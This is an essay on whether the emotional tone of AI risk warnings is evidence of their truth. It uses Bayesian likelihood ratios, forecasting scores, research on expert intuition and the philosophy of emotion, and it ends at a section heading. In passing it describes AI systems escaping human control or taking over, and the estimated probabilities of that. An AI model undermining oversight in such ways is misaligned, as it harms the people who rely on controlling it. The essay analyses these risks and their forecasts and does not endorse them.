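# Emotional Tone and Evidential Strength in Arguments about AI Risk

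## The question and the terms it needs

Warnings about artificial intelligence often come with fear, and dismissals of them with calm or scorn. Either manner can sway a listener who has not yet looked at the reasons. *Emotional tone* is the feeling a statement expresses or invites (fear, anger, hope, calm, scorn), as distinct from what it asserts. *Evidential strength* is how much the reasons and data given for a claim should change a careful person's belief in it. A statement can express strong feeling with no evidence behind it, or have strong evidence and express little feeling, so the question is whether tone is any guide to evidential strength or to the truth.

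Take one claim about AI and write it three ways:

- Alarmed: "It is horrifying. There is a one-in-ten chance that by 2070 humanity will have lost control of its AI systems for good."
- Neutral: "The probability that humanity will have permanently lost control of its AI systems by 2070 is 10%."
- Soothing: "Happily, the odds are nine to one that by 2070 humanity will not have lost control of its AI systems for good."

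All three sentences give the same probability for the same event by the same date. The alarmed wording suggests that the writer is afraid, and the soothing wording that the writer is at ease, though either writer may only want the reader to feel that way. Neither wording gives a reason to believe the 10%. A reader who has only the sentence learns, at most, something about the writer, and it is still an open question whether facts about the writer are connected to facts about AI.

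The figure is close to a real one. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%, in sober academic prose. He gave a number because he thought it would communicate better than a phrase like "significant risk". Soothing descriptions of the risk tend to leave out the number. Saying "We will almost certainly be fine" changes the claim as well as the tone, because a nine in ten chance of being fine is far from almost certain.

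### What AI risk claims assert

An *AI risk claim* is a statement that AI will or may cause serious harm, or that it will not. The definition includes denials because they are also predictions and can be just as wrong.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as the disruption of labor markets. Claims about malicious use are that people will use AI systems for fraud, cyberattacks, or making biological or chemical weapons. Claims about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues class as a malfunction, are that one or more AI systems will come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control will be extremely difficult or impossible. For that to happen, a system would need the capabilities to undermine control,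 a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. People who deny that this will happen can dispute any of these conditions. Some experts think AI will never have the capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) breaks arguments of this sort into premises, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. It would require writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more, while the system modifies itself and with no second chance after a failure. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, that breakthroughs will spread too quickly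 for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. He concludes that the dangers of misuse and runaway AI are overstated and manageable. The two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable. None of these premises is a feeling, and either man could present his argument in a panicked or a flat voice.

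Some dismissals dispute priorities rather than the danger itself. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the view that catastrophe from AI depends on human frailty, so effort should go into reducing that frailty rather than studying doomsday scenarios. Someone could hold this view and still think catastrophe likely.

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and from weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the evidence on risks from more advanced systems comes from modeling, laboratory studies and theory. The largest claims can't be checked by counting past cases, because there are none. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines P(doom), a common shorthand in these debates, as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and notes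 that there is no standard method for estimating it.

Forecasting tournaments do not fill the gap. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains that they use specific, time-bound and clearly verifiable questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession next year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 superforecasters and subject experts, did ask long-run questions, but according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), its organizers could promise prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded some participants for predicting their peers' forecasts, which tests knowledge of other forecasters. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a warning by Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock that nobody has worked out how to run a tournament on probabilities below 1%,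 and that nobody would live long enough to see it finish.

If an extinction prediction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, so every extinction warning that people are around to check will look like a false alarm. An unbroken record of failed doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### What tone is easily confused with

A speaker can make a grave claim in a calm tone. In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces it in full. The statement contains no exclamations or alarming adjectives. It may still frighten people, because extinction is frightening in any tone, so an audience's fear is poor evidence that the speaker was being alarmist.

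Scorn can mislead in a similar way. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" about 2030, but he also writes that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks. A reader who noticed only the scorn might group him with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang told CBS that there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Yet six days after his essay, Marcus listed Huang among the public figures he did not find credible.

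*Severity*, the size of the harm if the claim is true, is separate from both tone and probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the usual relation as

$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

The expected loss from an event is its probability times the average loss if it happens. A 1% chance of losing a million lives and a 10% chance of losing 100,000 both come to 10,000 expected deaths. A severe claim can therefore deserve attention even at a low probability, which is the principle behind *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The obvious objection, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could then demand anything by inventing a big enough disaster. In reply, the essay appeals to the expertise of the people raising the concern. This reply has some force, but it also shows the limit of the principle, since severity is a reason to investigate a claim and not a reason to believe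 it.

*Stated probability* is the number a speaker attaches to an event, and it means little unless the event is clearly defined. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks for a time horizon, assumptions about deployment, the evidence, and a definition of the endpoint. Public figures rarely supply these. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is well known for his estimate of 10% to 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, describes it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. In another interview, reported by Fortune, Hinton gave the same range for AI systems taking over. Those are different events, and neither version has a date. Comparisons between people have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the estimates of several AI company leaders at roughly 10% to 25%. It puts the average forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, as of March 2026, at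 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three of the five points. The gap may partly reflect real disagreement, but some of it surely comes from differences in the question.

*Stated confidence* is how sure speakers say they are of their own number. Hinton calls his a "wild guess" and commits only to a range of more than 1% and less than 99%. Huang's 0% leaves no room for doubt. Hinton therefore sounds much less sure of his warning than Huang does of his reassurance. Marcus, in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), complained that claims from Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders were all "uttered with perfect conviction" and all nonsensical. Altman and Huang were offering reassurance and Sanders was warning, so Marcus heard the same conviction on both sides.

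Confidence matters to the arithmetic as well. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the point that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on condition that its main argument is correct. If *A* stands for "the argument is correct" and *X* for the hazard, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A stated probability of 0% has the same weakness in its most extreme form, because it is right only if the speaker's reasoning cannot be wrong.

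### Three questions, three kinds of study

People who argue about tone often slide between three questions, and evidence on one of them does not settle the others.

Researchers can test whether tone changes belief by giving randomly chosen groups texts with the same content in different tones, then comparing what the groups believe. Psychologists have long studied the *affect heuristic* (judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels) and *fear appeals* (messages that try to change beliefs or behavior by describing a threat). It is hard to change the wording without changing the content. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this, though it studied language that describes AI in human terms rather than emotional language. The researchers edited published articles into paired versions with the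 same substance, so that a passage about how AI models "think" in one became a passage about "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. A separate group read articles warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Those articles had no calm version, so any change of opinion in that group could have come from either the claims or the alarming tone. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure only persuasion, not whether the resulting beliefs are true.

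Does tone predict accuracy? *Accuracy* is how closely a claim or forecast matches what happens. Answering the question requires a large set of past predictions, the outcome of each, and ratings of tone by people who do not know the outcomes. The set has to include calm predictions and forgotten ones, because a set of famous alarms would mostly show what makes an alarm famous. The largest AI claims have no outcomes yet, so any answer about them has to come from other fields or from smaller AI predictions that have already resolved, and it applies only to the extent that the cases are similar.

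Does sincere worry predict danger? The question is about the observer's state of mind, which the wording may hide, since a terrified engineer can write a flat memo and an unworried publicist can write an alarming one. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". In the same week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI firms to slow down, saying that addressing the risks "requires even more prudence", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Coxon sounds more worried, but the two phrases don't show whether he is, or which of them has the better grounds for worry. Marcus thought Coxon well placed to report what people inside the companies believe, but less well placed on some other matters.

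A study of sincere worry would have to establish what observers felt before the outcome, what they could see, and what then happened, including cases where they worried and nothing went wrong. Huang's remark that those predicting the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" belongs under this question. So does the reply that Nvidia profits from AI's expansion, which opens Huang's own calm to a charge of *motivated reasoning*, that is, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. Proving either charge would discredit the worry or the calm as a sign of how great the risk is, but it would not affect the arguments about capabilities and control.

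### Four measures

The *base rate* is how often claims or cases of a given kind turn out true, before anyone examines the one at hand. In a hypothetical collection of 200 warnings of one kind, if 20 came true, the base rate would be 10%.

The *likelihood ratio* is how often a sign appears when a claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. If 60% of the true warnings sounded alarmed and 30% of the false ones did, the ratio for an alarmed tone is 2. With 20 true warnings and 180 false ones, 12 true and 54 false warnings would sound alarmed, so an alarmed warning would have a 12 in 66 chance of being true, about 18%. If 60% of the false warnings had also sounded alarmed, the ratio would be 1, and 12 of the 120 alarmed warnings would be true, which is the base rate of 10%. A ratio of 1 therefore gives no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 would make an alarmed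 tone a reason to doubt the warning.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster rates 100 events at 30%, about 30 of them happen. Calibration alone has limited value. Someone who assigned 10% to each of the 200 warnings would be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which ones to heed.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

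Calibration and Brier scores both need many resolved questions, and when disasters are rare, a handful of questions can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe by a given date is 10%, and one person forecasts 10% while another forecasts 0%. Nine times in ten nothing happens, and the second person gets the better score, 0 against 0.01. Over many such questions, the second person's occasional score of 1 would bring their average to 0.10, against 0.09 for the first.

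## When the tone of a warning could be evidence: the theory

Bayes' rule fixes how far a sign such as an alarmed tone should move a belief. Take the odds that a warning is true before anyone hears the tone, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, and the result is the odds afterwards. With *T* for "the warning is true" and *A* for "it sounds alarmed",

$$\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(\neg T \mid A)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \neg T)}$$

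Most disagreements about tone turn out to be disagreements over the last fraction.

Suppose that one in ten warnings of some kind turns out to be true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, and that three speakers issue such warnings. The percentages for each speaker are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Speaker | Alarmed when the warning is true | Alarmed when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is true, after an alarmed warning | Chance it is true, after a calm warning |
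|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often alarmed | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| Always alarmed | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | never calm |
| Normally calm | 20% | 2% | 10 | 53% | 8% |

Out of 1,000 warnings from the normally calm speaker, 100 are true and 900 are false. The speaker sounds alarmed in 20 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones, so an alarmed warning is true 20 times in 38, or about 53% of the time. The often alarmed speaker sounds alarmed in 60 true warnings and 450 false ones, so an alarmed tone raises the probability that a warning is true only from 10% to about 12%.

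In this table, calm is weak evidence that a warning is false. The normally calm speaker delivers 80 of the 100 true warnings calmly, so a calm delivery lowers the probability that a warning is true only from 10% to about 8%. A listener can therefore have good reason to worry more when this person sounds frightened and still have little reason to relax when they don't.

The base rate matters as much as the ratio. If only one warning in a thousand were true, the same rare outburst would raise the probability to about 1%. Alarm from several people can be stronger evidence than alarm from one, but only if each became frightened separately. Two normally calm colleagues who became alarmed independently would raise the listener's probability from 10% to about 92%. If the second was alarmed only because the first was, the figure stays at 53%.

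### What pushes the ratio towards 1

Tone is informative only to the extent that the speaker would have sounded different if the claim were false. When people choose a tone for its effect, it no longer depends on whether the claim is true. Campaigns test messages on audiences before sending them, and the wording that tests best would do so whether or not the claim was true. Likewise, a press office that always reassures would issue the same soothing statement just before a disaster.

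Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. A *costly signal* is an act that people would rarely perform unless they believed what it implies. Carlsmith, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), gives "concerned experts signing letters and quitting their jobs" as evidence that could justify more worry in someone who hadn't expected it. Signing a letter takes little sacrifice, while resigning means giving up a salary and perhaps a career, though this is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich or has another offer. Jacob Coxon's departure from the AI industry therefore deserves more weight than the phrase "gambling with our lives" that went with it.

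Even a signal that is very hard to fake shows only that the sender is sincere, which limits how strongly it can support the warning. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real danger would worry 60% of the researchers placed to see it, and that 20% would worry if there were no danger. Sincere worry then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 80% of the worried and 40% of the unworried write in an alarmed tone, the ratio for the tone is 0.64 to 0.48, or about 1.3. If 20% of the worried resign in protest, and 1% of the unworried do so for show, the ratio for a resignation is 0.124 to 0.048, or about 2.6. A signal that was even harder to fake would have a ratio closer to 3 but not above it, as long as the danger affects the signal only by making researchers worry.

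Temperament, like calculation, makes tone weaker evidence, even when the speaker has no intent to persuade. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a flying phobia, who knows that once aboard, their gut estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up. This happens on every flight, so the fear carries no information about this one. A speaker's tone should therefore be compared with how the same speaker has sounded in the past, and this applies equally to people who never sound alarmed.

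A profession's norms can hide worry too. Scientists write flat papers because journals expect them to, and an activist who wrote that way would seem not to care. Where the norm of calm is strong, a calm paper offers almost no reassurance and an alarmed one is considerable evidence of worry, at least until people notice that alarm gets attention and start to express it more often.

It isn't obvious which tone a listener should expect from an honest speaker. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2015), thought people were justified in finding calm speakers more reliable than hysterical ones. A reader replied that he would take someone less seriously if they were calm in telling him his house was on fire. Both can be right, because a tone that is odd for its subject lowers the listener's trust, as in a hysterical lecture on tax policy or a languid report of a fire.

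### When the listener has the argument

So far, the listener has had little to go on besides the speaker's manner. A listener who also has the reasons is in a different position because of *screening off*, where one piece of information makes another redundant. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with the example of a sidewalk and a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs during 10% of the night, and when it runs the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should put it at 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night makes the sidewalk slippery only through the sprinkler.

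Yudkowsky applied this to authority. A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks, and a sensible listener believes the geologist. If both then produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at best a small advantage. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments produce expert belief, so a person who has examined the arguments has little left to learn from the expert's opinion. Tone sits one step further down the same chain:

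$$\text{danger} \rightarrow \text{evidence} \rightarrow \text{speaker's worry} \rightarrow \text{tone}$$

For anyone who knows the evidence, this gives

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{evidence, tone}) = P(\text{danger} \mid \text{evidence})$$

Ignoring this leads to double counting. Suppose a normally calm engineer sounds frightened about a test result, and a listener's probability rises from 10% to 53%. The listener then reads the full result and judges that it has a likelihood ratio of 6, which on its own takes 10% to 40%. The listener's probability should now fall to 40%. Multiplying in the engineer's fear as well would give 87%, because it would count the test result twice, once directly and once through her reaction.

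Screening off works only for listeners who can follow the argument. To others, Yudkowsky wrote, a technical case is just "impressive noises", and their belief has to rest on the speaker's standing. Most people who hear a dispute about whether training can make an AI system safe are in this position. He also conceded that authority always carries some weight, because a better authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and because judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come only from decades of work.

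A speaker's tone can also be evidence when it reflects information the listener can't inspect. If an employee who has seen unpublished results sounds worried, that worry is indirect evidence about the results, and its weight depends on the employee's judgment and sincerity. Roman Yampolskiy's and Yann LeCun's reasoning is public, so a competent reader can weigh their premises and disregard how either man sounds.

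Tone can also be a reason for doubt. Speakers choose which evidence to present and rarely present all of it. Yudkowsky's essay has a model for this, though he did not use it this way. Two dice are independent, but once you know that they add up to 7, learning that one shows a 6 tells you that the other shows a 1. The persuasiveness of a case is like the sum, because it reflects both the strength of the underlying evidence and the speaker's eagerness to persuade. For a given level of persuasiveness, more eagerness therefore points to weaker evidence. An eager tone, whether of panic or of good cheer, is then a reason to look for what the speaker left out.

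None of this justifies the *genetic fallacy*, which is rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from. "You only think that because you're frightened" may be true of a speaker whose argument is sound. The origin of a belief does affect how much weight the speaker's word deserves, which matters when the listener has nothing else to go on. But showing that the speaker would be frightened whether or not the claim was true only brings the ratio down to 1, which in the example returns the listener to the base rate of 10%. People who expose a warning as mere anxiety often treat it as refuted, as if the probability had fallen to 0%.

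### When the alarm comes from skill

How well a person's worry tracks danger depends on how they came to feel it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, because Klein was known for studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman for studying its failures, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues to what will happen, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback.

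Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor who hears that such a nurse is worried has evidence of infection, even when neither of them can state the argument for it. Researchers have since measured likelihood ratios for the worry of doctors and parents.

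Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. In Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting political events years ahead. Kahneman and Klein say such forecasts, like predictions of individual share prices, are made in a "zero-validity environment". Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

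Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that distinguishes a trained intuition from a faulty one, so the nurse and the forecaster can feel equally sure. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is. Flimsy, redundant evidence can therefore make people very confident, and they then state their conclusions too assertively. A better sign of skill is being willing to decline to judge. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer for their errors, typically resist requests for judgments outside their competence.

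Some near-term AI claims come fairly close to meeting the conditions. An analyst who reviews fraud attempts or the logs of misbehaving AI agents sees many cases and soon learns which were harmless, so her unease about a new one deserves attention. It deserves a little less after each new model release, because cues she learned on one system may fail on the next. The same is true when criminals change their methods.

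Claims about extinction meet neither condition. Nobody has practiced on past cases, and the feedback would come too late to train anyone. A gut sense of doom is therefore untrained, and so is a gut sense that things will work out as they always have. Long experience with AI systems is of limited help because of what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, can be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. A researcher may predict very well how a change in training will alter a model but have no trained sense of whether governments would respond in time to a dangerous one.

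Some parts of the argument about extinction are more predictable than others, however. Carlsmith points out that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the resources spent on training it. People who followed them had grounds to expect rapid progress. The rise in capability has therefore been a fairly regular environment, but there is no record of how systems far more capable than people behave. The two conditions also apply only to intuition. When someone offers premises and an inference, others can check the reasoning, and it can hold up even if the speaker's hunches are worthless.

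Philosophers have argued about whether an emotion justifies a belief whenever emotions of that kind tend to be correct. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, ties justification to emotional competences that a person has learned, which fits the nurses well. Harrison rejects reliability as the standard because of examples modelled on clairvoyance, in which a person's hunches happen to come true but the person has no idea why and no reason to trust them. Such a person doesn't seem justified in believing the hunches. A listener can be less demanding, because if someone's alarms do go off mostly when there is danger, others can use them as they use a smoke detector, without asking whether the person is justified.

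### Error, shortcut or perception

An older dispute about what emotions are for lies behind these questions. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Dan Kahan distinguishes three positions. One is the "rational weigher" theory, in which people calculate costs and benefits and their feelings are a byproduct. Kahan thinks the evidence rules this out, because people fit their estimates of risk to their feelings rather than the reverse.

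According to the "irrational weigher" theory, emotion is a mental shortcut. People who lack the time or information to analyze a risk rely on their feelings, which is better than nothing but leads to systematic errors. One of these is probability neglect, in which strong feelings make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. If fear works this way, an alarmed tone may still be some evidence of how severe a risk is, but almost none of how likely it is.

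Kahan defends a third position, the "cultural evaluator" theory, which holds that emotion is a way of perceiving what a risk means for the things one values. When they see news of a school shooting, egalitarians and communitarians see dead children and raise their estimate of the risks of private gun ownership. People with hierarchical or individualist values see staff whom the law had forbidden to bring guns, and raise their estimate of the risks of gun control. On this account, both groups have formed attitudes that express their commitments, and neither is miscalculating.

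In an experiment on nanotechnology, Kahan and four colleagues tested the second theory against the third. About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing of the technology, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If feeling were a stand-in for knowledge, it should matter less to people who know more, but it mattered more, both to participants who already knew something and to those who received information before giving their views. Kahan doesn't regard the result as conclusive, and informed people's feelings may simply sum up what they have learned. The experiment also measured only opinions, which could not be checked against nanotechnology's actual dangers.

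Kahan defends emotion, but his account gives a listener trying to estimate a probability almost as little help as the theory he attacks. He says the social meanings people respond to are unlikely to vary systematically with the actuarial size of a risk. An alarmed speaker would then reveal a lot about their values but little about how likely the harm is.

In Imperfect Cognitions' *Emotional Insight* (2016), the philosopher Michael Brady argues that fear prompts people to investigate a possible danger. Many of his colleagues hold that an emotion works like a perception, so that fear of a bull in a field is a reason to believe the bull is dangerous, just as seeing a car is a reason to believe a car is there. Brady argues that this view both overstates and understates what emotion does. Seeing the car settles whether it is there, but fear seizes people's attention and makes them look for features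 that would show whether the bull is dangerous.

The philosopher John Monteleone's review of Brady's book *Emotional Insight* gives the example of a person frightened by a lion. Fear may briefly stand in for reasons, but once the person has noticed the claws and teeth, being afraid adds no further justification. This is screening off again, reached from the philosophy of emotion instead of probability theory. On Monteleone's reading, Brady goes further and denies that the feeling is evidence at all, even before the person has searched for reasons. This has some appeal as a claim about how people may justify their own beliefs, but it is hard to reconcile with the nurses, whose unease was informative to others before anyone had found the reasons.

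Monteleone's main objection is that the search may not be honest. A dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him is not trying to find out who was at fault. Brady accepts that the need to find reasons often turns into a search for confirming ones, and says people need good habits of attention to counter it. A frightened person will therefore usually have collected more arguments than an unworried one. The extra arguments may be good, but fear is part of the reason there are more of them.

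### Fitting fear and probable events

Kahan borrows from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum the idea that emotions are judgments of value, which can be accurate or inaccurate. Fear is accurate when something one cares about is under threat. Whether fear is accurate in this sense depends on what is at stake as well as the chance of losing it, so it is a different question from whether the event is probable, though the two are easily confused.

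A passenger who learns that the plane has a one in ten chance of crashing is right to be terrified, even though it will probably land safely. A safe landing wouldn't show that the terror was a mistake. A 95% chance of rain on a picnic, however, is no cause for fear. So we can't infer that a danger is probable because it warrants fear, or that fear of it is foolish because it is improbable. If 10% is the right probability for a permanent loss of control to AI, "horrifying" may be exactly the right word for it.

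In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, the philosopher Sabine Roeser (2020) draws the line in a similar place but makes larger claims for emotion. She argues that we learn descriptive facts through empirical knowledge, judge the soundness of arguments through logic, and grasp what matters morally through emotion. All three are fallible, and none can replace another. In the program of a 2021 conference (KIT, 2021), she applied this idea to AI, arguing that people should pay attention to emotions when they weigh its promises and risks and consider which tasks to hand to machines. By her own division, though, the probability of a catastrophe is an empirical matter. Anger that a few companies are imposing a risk on everyone may be a sound response to an injustice, but it would be equally sound whether the probability were 1% or 20%.

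Madeleine Hayenhjelm, a critic of Roeser, objected that emotions can react only to a situation as someone presents it, so the description determines what will seem morally important. Roeser grants that reactions to abstract cases differ in reliability from reactions to concrete ones, and as a remedy she proposes deliberating with people who see the case differently. The objection bears directly on warnings about future AI systems, because nearly everyone is reacting to descriptions written by people with views of their own.

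### Moods that come first and feelings that come late

In the chain from danger to tone, evidence produces worry, but the economist Tyler Cowen thinks the mood often comes first. Marginal Revolution's *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011) describes people who choose a mood, such as optimism or pessimism, and then collect the views that match it. One of his examples is people who see that air and water have become cleaner and dismiss well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems because they want to counter anything pessimistic. During the pandemic, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that if defenders of Sweden's light restrictions believed that herd immunity would soon arrive, they should have stayed at home and waited for it, but they seemed keen to go out.

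If a mood came before the views, it is not evidence of whether they are true, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Cowen's idea is also a reason not to count one speaker's opinions as separate pieces of evidence. A person who believes that AI is empty hype and that it will soon take most people's jobs holds two opinions that share a mood but are hard to reconcile. Another writer at Econlib accepted the idea but thought Cowen's definition was faulty because three of his four examples don't fit it.

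Caplan replied that Cowen's account was incomplete because some moods are signs of accuracy. He borrowed a test from the writer Alex Epstein. A reasonable person who became convinced that fossil fuels were a grave danger would feel sorrow, gratitude for what the fuels had made possible, resignation at giving them up, and determination to find the best substitutes. Caplan argued that activists who show none of these feelings are probably not reasonable, though he added that the absence of these feelings in any one activist "doesn't mean he's wrong." He also said anyone with the time and expertise to check the claims should ignore the moods.

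The test depends on knowing how a reasonable believer would feel, and Caplan's readers doubted that he knew. One suspected that a hundred people picked at random would not agree on the right mixture of emotions. Another thought that after decades of known danger, outrage and frustration had become the reasonable response. A third pointed out that people who already distrusted oil companies would feel no sorrow at further bad news about them. Caplan had guessed both percentages in the likelihood ratio, and he closed his post by asking what research there was on mood and accuracy. Someone applying the test to AI would ask why a person who gives extinction a one in ten chance sounds so cheerful.

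Carlsmith's essay suggests that feelings lag behind beliefs. He first heard of AI risk in 2013 and laughed. He later took the argument seriously, but it still felt unreal. Many people he met in the field were also convinced intellectually but expected normal life to continue. He compares them to young men going to war who would have agreed beforehand that friends would die but had not taken it in. A speaker's calm is therefore weak evidence that they don't believe the frightening number they give.

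The lag can also distort a person's probability estimates. In 2023, Carlsmith imagined someone who thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6, then years away, will be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. To be consistent, they should put the chance at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% now. But the danger feels less real from a distance, so they imagine being only 20% worried in the frightening case and arrive at 18%. Carlsmith had made this kind of mistake himself. Before he settled on more than 10%, his published estimate of catastrophe by 2070 was 5%, and he had put the chance of the relevant AI systems existing by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe if such systems existed, though he expected to be far more scared than that.

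A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Suppose the probability is *p* and there is a chance *q* that it will rise to *x* times *p*. The average is then at least *q* × *x* × *p*, which can't exceed *p*, so *q* can be no more than 1/*x*. A person who puts catastrophe at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and at most 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of doom, who should be just as sure that they will never become much more hopeful.

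Worry can still grow somewhat without breaking the rule. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will announce it. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. A jump to 50% would require further evidence that the waterfall was a big one.

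This affects how to interpret the alarm of a previously calm person, the case given a ratio of 10. If the alarm followed a surprising result, the high ratio may be justified. If it followed the release of a model about as capable as the person had predicted, they would probably have felt the same alarm whether or not catastrophe was coming, and the ratio falls back towards 1. The alarm may still show that the person's earlier estimate doesn't match their new feeling, and the listener then has to decide which to believe. Carlsmith calls this a judgment call. He tends to trust his later self, who will have more data, but he wouldn't trust the nervous flyer in the same way.

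## Experiments on how feelings shape judgments of risk

Listeners' own feelings influence how they judge a risk, even after they have worked out how much weight to give a speaker's alarm. Psychologists call the sense that something is good or bad *affect*, and they began studying its role in risk judgments because of a puzzle in survey answers. In the world, risk and benefit tend to rise together, because useful activities may be dangerous or safe, but societies usually ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. In surveys, however, people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk.

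In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people tended to see riskier things as less beneficial, and that this pattern was linked to how much they liked the thing they were rating. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people base both judgments on the same overall feeling. A person's mental images of nuclear power, for example, carry good and bad feelings picked up over the years. When asked how risky it is, the person consults the overall feeling, which comes to mind faster than a list of accidents and safeguards. If that feeling is bad, the person rates nuclear power as both very risky and not very beneficial.

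A rival explanation does not involve feelings. Someone rating the benefits of cars might lower the rating to account for deaths, and might also lower their rating of the risks to account for how useful cars are. Finucane and colleagues ran two studies to distinguish between the explanations.

### Time pressure and one-sided information

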